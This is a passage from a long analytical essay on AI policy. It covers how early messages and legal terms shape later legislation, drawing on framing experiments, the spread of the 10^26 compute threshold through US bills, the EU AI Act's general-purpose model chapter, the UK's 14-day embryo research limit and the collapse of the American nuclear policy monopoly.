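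On these assumptions, the first side can never quite catch up by repeating its message once a week. Another week of repetition would bring its total to 0.9375, and a second to about 0.97, but the total would always stay below 1. But the rate of forgetting makes a large difference. If each message kept 60 per cent of its influence from one week to the next, the same three messages would add up to about 1.18, and the first side would be ahead.

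The second side's lead also shrinks if it speaks only once. On the original assumptions, a week after its message it leads by 0.5 to 0.4375. The date of the decision therefore matters as much as the order of the speakers. A lobbyist who knows when a committee will vote can arrange to speak the day before, but in AI policy the date is often unknown until very late.

The arithmetic gives the third hearing of a message the same weight as the first, although people may get bored or annoyed. It also assumes that everyone forgets at the same rate, that the second side stays silent for three weeks, and that people judge the later message fairly. If the earlier repetitions made them discount it by a quarter, its weight would fall from 1 to 0.75 and the first side would win.

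Applying the same invented rate to the health care experiment helps show which result needs such an explanation. People in the repetition condition read two articles for the first side, then four, then four more, before reading two for the other side. If an article's weight halves with each later round, the first side's ten articles are worth 3.25 and the opposition's two are worth 2. The first side should therefore win through volume alone, and it did win.

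Among people who chose their own reading, those who began with inequality read two articles on that side, then about one more for it than against it in each middle session. After halving, this comes to about 1, compared with 2 for the opposition. The opposition should therefore have won comfortably, but it did not. Slower forgetting could explain part of this. The rest probably comes from the certainty people gained and their low opinion of the later articles.

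### How far this applies outside the laboratory

The choice of health care favoured the first frame. It affected participants personally, and almost 10 per cent of Americans at the time called it the country's most important problem. Druckman and colleagues suspect that they would have got different results with a less prominent subject, because people with weak opinions look for less information and are less selective about it. AI was a less prominent subject in 2019, when Perry and Uuk were recommending early work on it, and the Gallup figure that Segerie cites suggests that it stayed that way for years. So what advocates say in the early years of an issue, when they meet the least opposition, may also be forgotten most quickly.

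The effects of election advertising can also fade quickly. Alan Gerber and other political scientists randomised television advertisements early in the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. The advertisements swayed voters immediately, but the effect was gone within days. Few voters had any reason to look for more information at that stage, and no further advertisements followed.

A study of a 2010 congressional race in Illinois found a more lasting effect. In May, researchers showed 48 voters a version of one candidate's website, chosen at random, and they contacted the voters again in October. Of those who had seen the Democrat's site, 57 per cent had since looked for information about her, compared with 24 per cent of those who had seen the Republican's. People who had looked up the candidate they first saw also changed their preferences less. Five months is much closer than three weeks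 to the time a bill spends under consideration, but the sample is tiny, and people who look things up may have had firmer opinions to begin with.

In *Getting Real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese examined how long the effect of a single frame lasts. They showed participants a frame, then tested 625 people after 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks. The effects were surprisingly persistent, especially among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. People who know very little may not take the frame in, while those who know a lot have other information to set against it. Because nobody supplied an opposing frame during the delay, the experiment shows how quickly a message fades on its own. Participants who remembered the frame after two weeks may still have been ready to drop it for a better one, as Chong and Druckman's participants mostly were.

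Chong and Druckman found in *Counterframing Effects* (2013) that how often and how soon a late-arriving group should reply depends on its audience. A late reply can work well on people with weak opinions because they have largely forgotten the original argument, but strong opinions are much harder to change this way. Both kinds of people may sit on the same committee, which makes it hard for a lobbyist to choose a strategy.

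Even a frame that lasts may not change what people do. Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing in their meta-analysis *Real, but Limited* (2022). On average, frames had a medium-sized effect on attitudes but a negligible effect on behaviour, which is what an advocate has to change to get a legislator to vote for a bill.

### Which AI messages are stronger

All of this assumes the frames are similarly strong. In an earlier experiment, Chong and Druckman found that when people heard a strong frame and a weak one together, the strong one had more influence even if the weak one was repeated. A group that reaches policymakers first with a weak message could therefore lose to a later group with a stronger one. For AI, the main dispute is whether warnings of human extinction are a weak frame.

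*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports a test of messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise the public. Those about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, did worst in every demographic group.

They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and defend their existing views when reminded of death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI self-improvement seems unrealistic to them. And they remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover. The authors add that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of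 Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

The first of these reasons, fear of death, fits their own example poorly, since the story that finally got people's attention was also about death. Trippenbach and colleagues would reply that parents can easily imagine losing a child. That is plausible, but it suggests that people's reactions depend much more on how easily they can imagine a danger than on fear of death. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film that moved public opinion by depicting a nuclear war, and they attribute its effect to people's memories of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of Europe. If so, people can respond to the prospect of mass death once they have something to compare it with, and they may come to have such a comparison for AI.

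The authors are not neutral. They set out to build public demand for regulation, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, whose surveys they cite heavily. They accept extinction as a real danger and don't want people to worry less about it. They advise recruiting the public through other concerns and using the resulting pressure to get laws that also reduce the largest risks.

Social Change Lab's randomised, preregistered trial of March 2026 offers better evidence on how the messages rank. Researchers measured the willingness to act of 3,467 British adults after they read about different harms from AI. On an index with environmental harms set at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of readers willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation,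 which is a more demanding test than asking whether they would.

Extinction came last in both tests, but jobs were among the strongest themes in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues and only middling in the British one. Differences in wording or nationality might explain this, or people may worry a lot about losing their jobs without thinking a petition would help. Opposing a particular data centre is easier, because somebody has to approve it and can be persuaded not to.

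Such a ranking can also go out of date. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone reached a far larger audience than any message about jobs had. This makes it hard to believe Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the subject. It doesn't refute the trial, since many people can read a post and do nothing. Neither test varied the messenger or the week's news, both of which probably mattered in Coxon's case.

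Critics have also long complained that extinction messages distract people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about those risks without lowering concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry throughout.

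Hoes and Gilardi have shown that one concern about AI need not crowd out the other in a citizen's mind. This is reassuring for Stix and Maas, who feared that advocates for the two causes would treat policymakers' attention as zero-sum. However, a survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once, while a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on biased hiring software. The finding therefore leaves open whether the two causes compete for committees' time.

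None of these AI experiments tested what happens when one side speaks first and another replies weeks later. An extinction message might score badly in an immediate test and still be the one people remember a month later, or it might be the one they forget fastest.

### From citizens to legislators

Legislators differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could favour either side. They have to take positions, often in public, so they have more reason than most people to form an opinion while they listen. An aide who writes a memo after a meeting has already turned the briefing into a judgement. Legislators and aides are therefore more like Chong and Druckman's participants who rated each statement by its effect on their support than those who rated the wording.

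Politicians also seem no better than other people at resisting a frame. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the researchers framed the choice. They were also more likely than ordinary citizens to prefer whichever option the researchers presented as the status quo, and to persist with a failing project they had already invested in. If these results are typical, early advocates gain most when they get a politician to commit to something.

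Evidence may not undo a policymaker's commitment to a first view of AI. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard et al., 2019) reports survey experiments in which the existing attitudes of 954 Danish politicians biased how they interpreted information. More evidence increased this bias, contrary to the researchers' expectations. But these were long-standing political attitudes, and few legislators have had comparable attitudes to AI for long. An opinion formed in one briefing in 2023 may be much easier to change.

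Legislators differ most from participants in the health care experiment in what they hear between messages. The participants heard nothing from the opposition for three weeks unless they looked for it. A member of Congress who takes an interest in AI soon hears from companies, campaigners and constituents, whether or not she asks. Druckman and colleagues expect that when people hear many competing messages and don't seek information themselves, the messages cancel out. More motivated people might still hold on to an early message because they keep looking for support for it, though other researchers have found that enough contrary information can eventually overcome this tendency.

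Many of the state legislators whom Schiff and Schiff emailed in 2021 had probably heard little about AI from anyone, so a first message would have faced less competition.

Staff in legislators' offices also come and go. When a staffer takes another job, her running judgement leaves with her. The office may keep her memo, but her successor will read it alongside newer material. An advocate who briefed the office two years ago may have to start again. A message that has been written into a statute remains there when staff leave.

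Finally, the message that works best on citizens may not work best on legislators. The inequality frame was effective in the experiment, but it appeared in only 6 per cent of the 387 *New York Times* articles that Druckman and colleagues examined from the real debate over health care reform, while cost appeared in 73 per cent. They think the Obama administration avoided the inequality frame because the moderates and industry groups whose support it needed would have rejected it. For AI advocates, the extinction message shows the opposite pattern. It did worst with the British public in Social Change Lab's trial but helped ControlAI win signatures from British politicians, although those politicians were a self-selected group. A fairer comparison would give the same messages to citizens, legislators and their staff, in both orders and several weeks apart, and record whether the legislators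 later acted differently.

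## How early terms become fixed in law

A term written into a statute remains there even if people forget about it, but legislatures can amend statutes and presidents can revoke executive orders. Some early terms still last for decades. The usual explanation is path dependence, which Stix and Maas had in mind when they warned that AI policy would soon become difficult to change.

### Why early choices get harder to change

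*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), by the political scientist Paul Pierson, gives the standard account of how early political choices become fixed. Pierson borrowed the idea from economics, where Brian Arthur had used it to explain how an inferior technology can keep its market once enough people have adopted it.

Suppose a country decides that private auditors rather than government inspectors will check AI models. The auditors hire staff and the government writes licensing rules, and neither can recover what it spent if the policy changes (setup costs). After a few years the auditors are good at the work, while nobody has learned to do an inspector's job (learning). Insurers and foreign regulators begin to accept the auditors' certificates, which makes a certificate more useful to everyone who holds one (coordination). Companies expect the system to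 continue, so they organise their records around it, and students train as auditors (adaptation). Inspectors might still be the better idea, but switching to them now would take far more money and effort than choosing them at the start.

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a bad law has no competitor, and changing it usually takes the consent of several institutions. The people who benefit from a law also gain money and standing they can use to defend it. The auditors, for example, would soon have a trade association to lobby for them.

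Pierson illustrates the importance of timing with the Pólya urn, a standard example in probability. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. Over many draws the share of red settles, but it can settle anywhere from almost none to almost all. The expected final share of red is two-thirds if the first draw is red and one-third if it is black, a difference of 33 percentage points. By the hundredth draw the urn holds 101 balls, and the colour drawn changes the expected share by only about one point. The urn is a simple form of the first-mover argument, but its first draw is random and it is never emptied partway through.

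A law can last because it still works, or because nobody cares enough to change it, so persistence alone doesn't prove path dependence. To show path dependence, a researcher would need evidence that the law became harder to change as people built on it, and that this is why it lasted.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Advocates who act early in a technology's life, when governments can steer it easily, act when people know least about what harm it will do. By the time governments know, the economy depends on the technology, and steering it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and later writers named it Collingridge's dilemma. One of his examples is a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

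Stix and Maas say much less about this ignorance than about flexibility, but it may be the bigger problem for anyone writing a definition. If the royal commission had permanently fixed the terms of British motoring law, the law would have stayed focused on dust.

Collingridge recommended that governments make choices that are easy to reverse, rather than wait, so that people can correct them as they learn. This advice is hard to combine with the first-mover argument, because if the people who wrote a term can easily correct it, their opponents can easily replace it.

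### Where 10^26 came from

Training compute is the total number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train an AI model. A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at some level of training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Operations per second are more like the car's speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from 2024, confuses the two. It gives the best-known threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is far faster than any existing computer, instead of 10^26 operations in total.

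President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first government measure to use a compute threshold. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the order also covered computing clusters that had very fast networks and could exceed 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs use well under half of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so a month is more realistic.

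It is not entirely clear who chose 10^26, but the most likely source is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. In an appendix on how a law might identify potentially dangerous models, they wrote that one simple approach would be to cover any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP" (floating-point operations). They liked such a threshold because it is objective, developers can work out before training whether a model will cross it, and anyone who can afford that much compute can afford to comply. They estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million or more. They also proposed exempting models below that level, so that academics and small companies would know the rules did not apply to them.

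But Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation and thought none of the available definitions was fully satisfactory. Their paper first appeared in July 2023, but its latest version is from 7 November, a week after the order, so the example could have been added after the order. However, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) credits Anderljung and colleagues, along with a paper that came out only in 2024, with suggesting the number. It adds that 10^26 was more than any existing model had used.

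The research organisation RAND had more to do with the reporting duty. In April 2023, its president, Jason Matheny, suggested to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, be used to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny, 2023). The order did this six months later. In a hostile letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the thresholds (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations from RAND's September 2023 Senate testimony (Alstott, 2023). RAND's spokesperson said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions.

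If Politico was right, this early approach succeeded about as well as one can. But that doesn't show that RAND supplied the number. A drafter who needed one in the autumn of 2023 could have found it in the literature or looked for a round figure above GPT-4's.

### The number in later laws and bills

The training threshold of 10^26 operations has appeared in one bill after another, although nobody seems to have meant it to last. "Frontier AI Regulation" (Anderljung et al.) gave it as an example, Biden's executive order used it until the Commerce Secretary set another figure, and Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, treated it as temporary.

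| Text | Date | Trigger | Main duties | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, safety test results and security measures to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million; separate rule for fine-tuning | Adopt a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Vetoed September 2024 |
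| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | At first, more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million; after amendment in 2026, much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
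| Utah HB 286 | 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties from $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety and child protection plans, report incidents within 15 days | Stopped in the state Senate |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; extra duties for larger developers | Publish a safety framework, undergo audits, report incidents | In committee |

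President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule the previous September but had not finished it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the order an important precedent that proved compute-based reporting workable. That overstates what the order showed, because the government had no independent way to check what companies reported. But the order did set a precedent for legislators. Wiener had put its compute threshold into a bill nearly a year before the revocation, and legislators in both parties kept using it afterwards.

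Legislators kept the order's definition but little else, so agreeing on the definition has not committed them to any particular policy. The order required companies to give the government information, while SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits and SB 53 mostly makes them publish documents. H.R. 9925 would go further and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model.

Even a failed bill can keep a definition in circulation. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that HB 286 died in the Utah Senate after the White House opposed it. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

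### Copying or the lack of a better measure

The order may not have influenced the drafters. If compute is the only practical way to decide which models a law should cover, they would have chosen a compute threshold anyway. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, told AP that the number was "by general consensus" about the best measure available.

There is a good case for basing a law on training compute. A law based on dangerous capabilities would address the risk more directly, but as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. There is also no standard test, and a developer could train a model to get whichever score kept it outside the law. Compute has none of these problems. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, objected that there was "no clear scientific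 support" for using it as a proxy for risk. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) partly agrees, describing compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. It therefore treats a threshold only as a first filter for identifying developers whose models deserve a closer look.

However, this explains why drafters count operations, not why so many of them chose 10^26. They could have chosen another number, since researchers had also proposed 10^27, and European negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, when Biden's order was already public. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill on testing advanced models also has a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, so the method appeals to people with quite different politics.

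The wording is better evidence of copying. Biden's order refers to "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." The same words appear in SB 53, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, and in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The California and House texts also both define a foundation model as one "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks." Most people would have written "different tasks" or "distinct tasks", so the House drafters almost certainly consulted the California law.

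The order's less famous number is an even better test. A Senate bill, S. 5616, defines a covered data centre by the same theoretical maximum capacity, 10^20 operations, and GovInfo's copy repeats the order's phrase "physically co-located machines". Data centres are easy to measure in other ways, such as by electricity use or number of chips, so the lack of a better measure can't explain this choice.

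Drafters probably chose compute because the alternatives were worse, and copied the 10^26 threshold because it already existed. They also had a reason to match each other, which is Pierson's coordination effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to SB 53, and her office presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that H.R. 9925's preemption clause, which would override state laws, is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. A company that already knows whether California's law covers it would also know whether the federal law does.

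Drafters did change other numbers. In June 2026 the discussion draft that became H.R. 9925 defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later the bill required revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, both over three years. This would cover a company that spends heavily before it has many customers. Drafters didn't have to keep the 10^26 threshold, so it is more like a default than a commitment that has become too hard to abandon. Until a federal law adopts it, Congress can change it by editing the bill.

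### How the number has aged

When Biden signed the order, its threshold of 10^26 operations was about five times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The threshold was chosen to cover the next generation of models, and current models now exceed it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 had passed it by February 2025. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told AP in 2024 that the measure was already starting to become obsolete because developers were doing more with less compute.

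A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of the compute budget. If that rate held for the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026, the saving would be:

2^(38/9) ≈ 19

A developer could then match a 10^26 model from 2023 with about 5 × 10^24 operations. To cover models of the same ability, a legislature would have to set the threshold at half the European level. The calculation also leaves out improvements made after training, which by the article's estimate can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. But compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies, which is a reason to raise it.

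Biden's order and the AI Act both allowed officials to raise or lower the threshold. H.R. 9925 would allow a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, only to raise it. The bill directs this official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although such advances are usually a reason to lower a threshold. A one-way rule has some merit, since Anderljung and colleagues had warned of "regulatory creep", in which an agency gradually extends its own reach. But it would turn a researcher's example into a floor that only another act of Congress could lower, at a time when the number is probably already too high for its original purpose.

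### The AI Act's added chapter

Legislators can also preserve an early design by adding to it, which political scientists call layering. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It put heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, and required little more than disclosure for chatbots. Most other systems had no new duties.

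A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme well, because the same model can write poems and screen job applicants. Some member states had noticed the difficulty before ChatGPT came out. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, tried to fit the new technology into the old categories. By December 2022 it had agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses.

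After ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament wanted separate rules for the models themselves. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. IBM's Christina Montgomery had said much the same to US senators, but the argument was stronger in Brussels because the Commission's own proposal was designed to regulate applications. The three governments still lost on the main point, as the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, with documentation duties for nearly all of them and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

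The Act presumes that a model belongs to the stricter class if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter class if it is just as capable.

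Setting the threshold at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 made the EU's law much broader. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that very few companies had spent $100 million on a training run, but that many had spent over $10 million, roughly the cost of 10^25 operations. Clark (2024) therefore predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, so he was probably right, at least about the number of models.

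The Commission's original categories remained in place throughout. Negotiators had spent two years deciding which uses belonged on the high-risk list, and starting over would have meant reopening those bargains shortly before the European elections of 2024. That looks like path dependence, but sorting by use is also a sensible way to regulate most AI systems, so the design might have survived on its merits.

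The duties for general-purpose models, a late addition to the 2021 proposal, began to apply in August 2025, well before the high-risk duties at its core are due. Most of the high-risk duties were meant to follow a year later, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

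The people who shaped that proposal got categories that have lasted, but they have not yet got the obligations those categories were meant to trigger. Even the Omnibus, which changed the dates, kept the categories. It banned AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent by adding them to the existing list of prohibited practices.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

AI law is too young to show what makes an early term last for decades. A better example is the rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

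The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended limiting research on embryos to the first 14 days after fertilisation. At about day 15 a faint line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo, marking where the body will form. Until then the embryo can still split into twins, so the committee could argue that no particular individual had begun to develop.

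The biology didn't require the limit on embryo research to be exactly 14 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, while the British Medical Association favoured 14. An American ethics board had already recommended 14 days in 1979, but no federal law followed. Warnock later stressed that a law needs a limit people can apply without arguing about it, and that a number of days is easy to count.

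The limit nearly failed. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all embryo research, and in 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for the second reading of Enoch Powell's bill to ban it. Supporters of research stopped the bill by using up the available parliamentary time. That year, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College set up a voluntary authority to license research under Warnock's rules, and scientists and patients started a campaign group called Progress. When Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, the limit had been in use for five years. The Act made it a crime to break the limit and created a permanent regulator.

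This history supports only part of the first-mover argument. Warnock's committee did set the terms early, and MPs in 1990 mostly argued about whether to allow research up to 14 days or not at all. But the government had commissioned the committee, which worked for two years, and supporters then spent six more years defending its recommendation. Without their campaign and the voluntary authority, Parliament might well have passed Powell's ban instead of adopting the recommendation.

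After 1990 the limit had several of the supports Pierson describes. The regulator and the laboratories learned to work with it, and other countries adopted the same number, which made international collaboration easier. Scientists also came to value it as a protection, because they could tell a worried public exactly where research stopped. A proposal to move the limit would have given opponents a chance to reopen the whole question. Parliament changed much of the Act in 2008 but kept the 14-day limit.

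For most of this time, however, the 14-day rule hardly restricted researchers, because they couldn't keep embryos alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. Pressure to change it soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and Britain's regulator has since supported the same figure. Scientists can also now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, and since these involve no fertilisation, it isn't obvious when to start counting the days.

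The 14-day limit therefore went untested for about 30 years, whereas developers reached the compute threshold of 10^26 operations in less than two years. Crossing that threshold is also legal and brings only paperwork and perhaps an audit, so developers have less reason to oppose it than embryologists now have to oppose the 14-day limit. The embryo limit also has stronger legal protection, because only Parliament can change it, and ministers who tried would have to reopen an Act that also determines who a child's legal parents are and what clinics may do with frozen embryos.

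## How later events replace early terms

The 14-day limit lasted partly because for decades nobody could reach it. Most early terms have to survive accidents, elections and new inventions, and many don't. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's proposal for their best-known book, describes several that failed. Americans in 1955 expected nuclear power to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", and two decades later they thought it dangerous. Over a similar period they came to associate pesticides with cancer instead of progress. In both cases an industry and its allies in government had set the terms early, held them for years and then lost them rather quickly.

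### Why settled terms collapse

Baumgartner and Jones start from the fact that Congress and the president can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists in agencies, committees and industry. When a single interest dominates such a group, it has a policy monopoly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes a monopoly as an institution that makes the policy and a simple, attractive idea, called the policy image, that justifies leaving the institution alone. Outsiders who believe that a subject is technical and going well have little reason to interfere, so pressure for change usually fades (negative feedback).

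Critics who cannot win inside a policy monopoly look for another venue, such as a court, a state government or a different congressional committee. To get a hearing there, they usually have to describe the issue differently. For instance, agriculture committees handled tobacco while people thought of it as a crop, and health committees took it up once people thought of it as a cause of disease. The new description attracts new participants, who bring more attention and criticism. Each change makes the next more likely (positive feedback), so a monopoly that has resisted pressure for decades can collapse within a few years. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to dropping grains of sand on a pile, where one more grain occasionally starts a landslide.

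Early arrangements tend to reinforce themselves in both this account and Pierson's, but in this one they do so only as long as the same people make the decisions.

Baumgartner and Jones later looked at federal budgets, a test less open to the objection that they had chosen dramatic cases. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, reports that among about 3,300 annual changes in spending categories, 75 were increases of more than 160 per cent. A normal distribution would be expected to produce only 15 to 20 extreme values. Large, sudden changes are therefore a regular feature of American government, although budgets cannot show that a new image caused them.

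### The nuclear case

From 1947 to 1974, a group centred on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) controlled American nuclear policy, according to *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*. The AEC both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Its partners were the electric utilities and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which also wanted more reactors.

Some of the early criticism came from John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC laboratory and argued from 1969 that the radioactivity reactors release in normal operation could cause cancer and genetic damage. The AEC proposed stricter limits in 1971, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*. That July, opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland won a court ruling that the AEC must assess the environmental effects of reactors itself rather than rely on the utilities' reports.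 They based their case on a new environmental law that covered federal agencies in general. Licensing stopped for 18 months. In 1972 an alliance of sixty groups joined long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, where activists accused the AEC of hiding its own engineers' doubts. Congress replaced the AEC with a separate safety regulator in 1975 and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

Baumgartner and Jones tracked the change of image by counting favourable and unfavourable titles in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazine articles. They also counted congressional hearings, work that grew into the larger database described in *Studying Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson). By the 1970s negative articles were beginning to outnumber positive ones, and more committees were taking up the subject.

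*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) measured how long regulators took to review reactors before and after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average. Applications that were pending at the time took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Reviews for operating licences lengthened from 21 months to 46. But review times had started to rise in the late 1960s, so the ruling explains only part of the delay.

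An earlier study by Cohen, which Benson summarises, found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to new plants. But permits took about 11 months longer when opponents questioned a plant's ability to prevent or contain accidents. Cohen thought the main cause of the delay was the regulator's own uncertainty about safety. If so, the objections may have identified doubts the regulator already had.

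Magazines and regulators had both changed course on nuclear power years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident didn't turn Americans against it, as many people think. It confirmed a bad image that was already widespread. An accident in October 1966, when part of the core melted at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, had much less effect, and few Americans heard about it. Three Mile Island was more frightening, since more than 100,000 people fled their homes, while nobody had to leave Detroit. Still, the contrast suggests that the effect of an accident depends on what people already believe.

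Critics of nuclear power may not deserve all the credit for stopping the industry's growth. Terry Lodge, a lawyer who had fought nuclear plants, compared activists to gnats around the head of a giant that collapsed under its own weight. Construction costs far exceeded budgets, interest rates were high, and utilities lowered their forecasts of demand.

The nuclear industry still benefited from its early advantage after it lost the public's sympathy. About a hundred reactors kept running for decades because the programme was too advanced to reverse easily by the time opinion turned. The industry's critics won a separate regulator, which outlasted both their protests and the public's sympathy for them.

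### From bias to extinction

AI has had several official images since 2016, and none lasted nearly as long as the image of nuclear power as cheap energy. One likely reason is that no institution controlled AI policy the way the Atomic Energy Commission, which had its own committee in Congress and the power to issue licenses, controlled nuclear policy. Newcomers therefore didn't have to break up a monopoly on policy to be heard.

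Early official statements on AI combined enthusiasm with ethical concerns. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that G7 ministers added an annex on "human centric" AI to their 2017 declaration, and that G7 leaders warned in 2019 about unequal economic effects and risks to privacy and democracy. Most of these concerns were about harms that were already happening or easy to foresee. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months prominent researchers and executives were warning that AI could cause human extinction.

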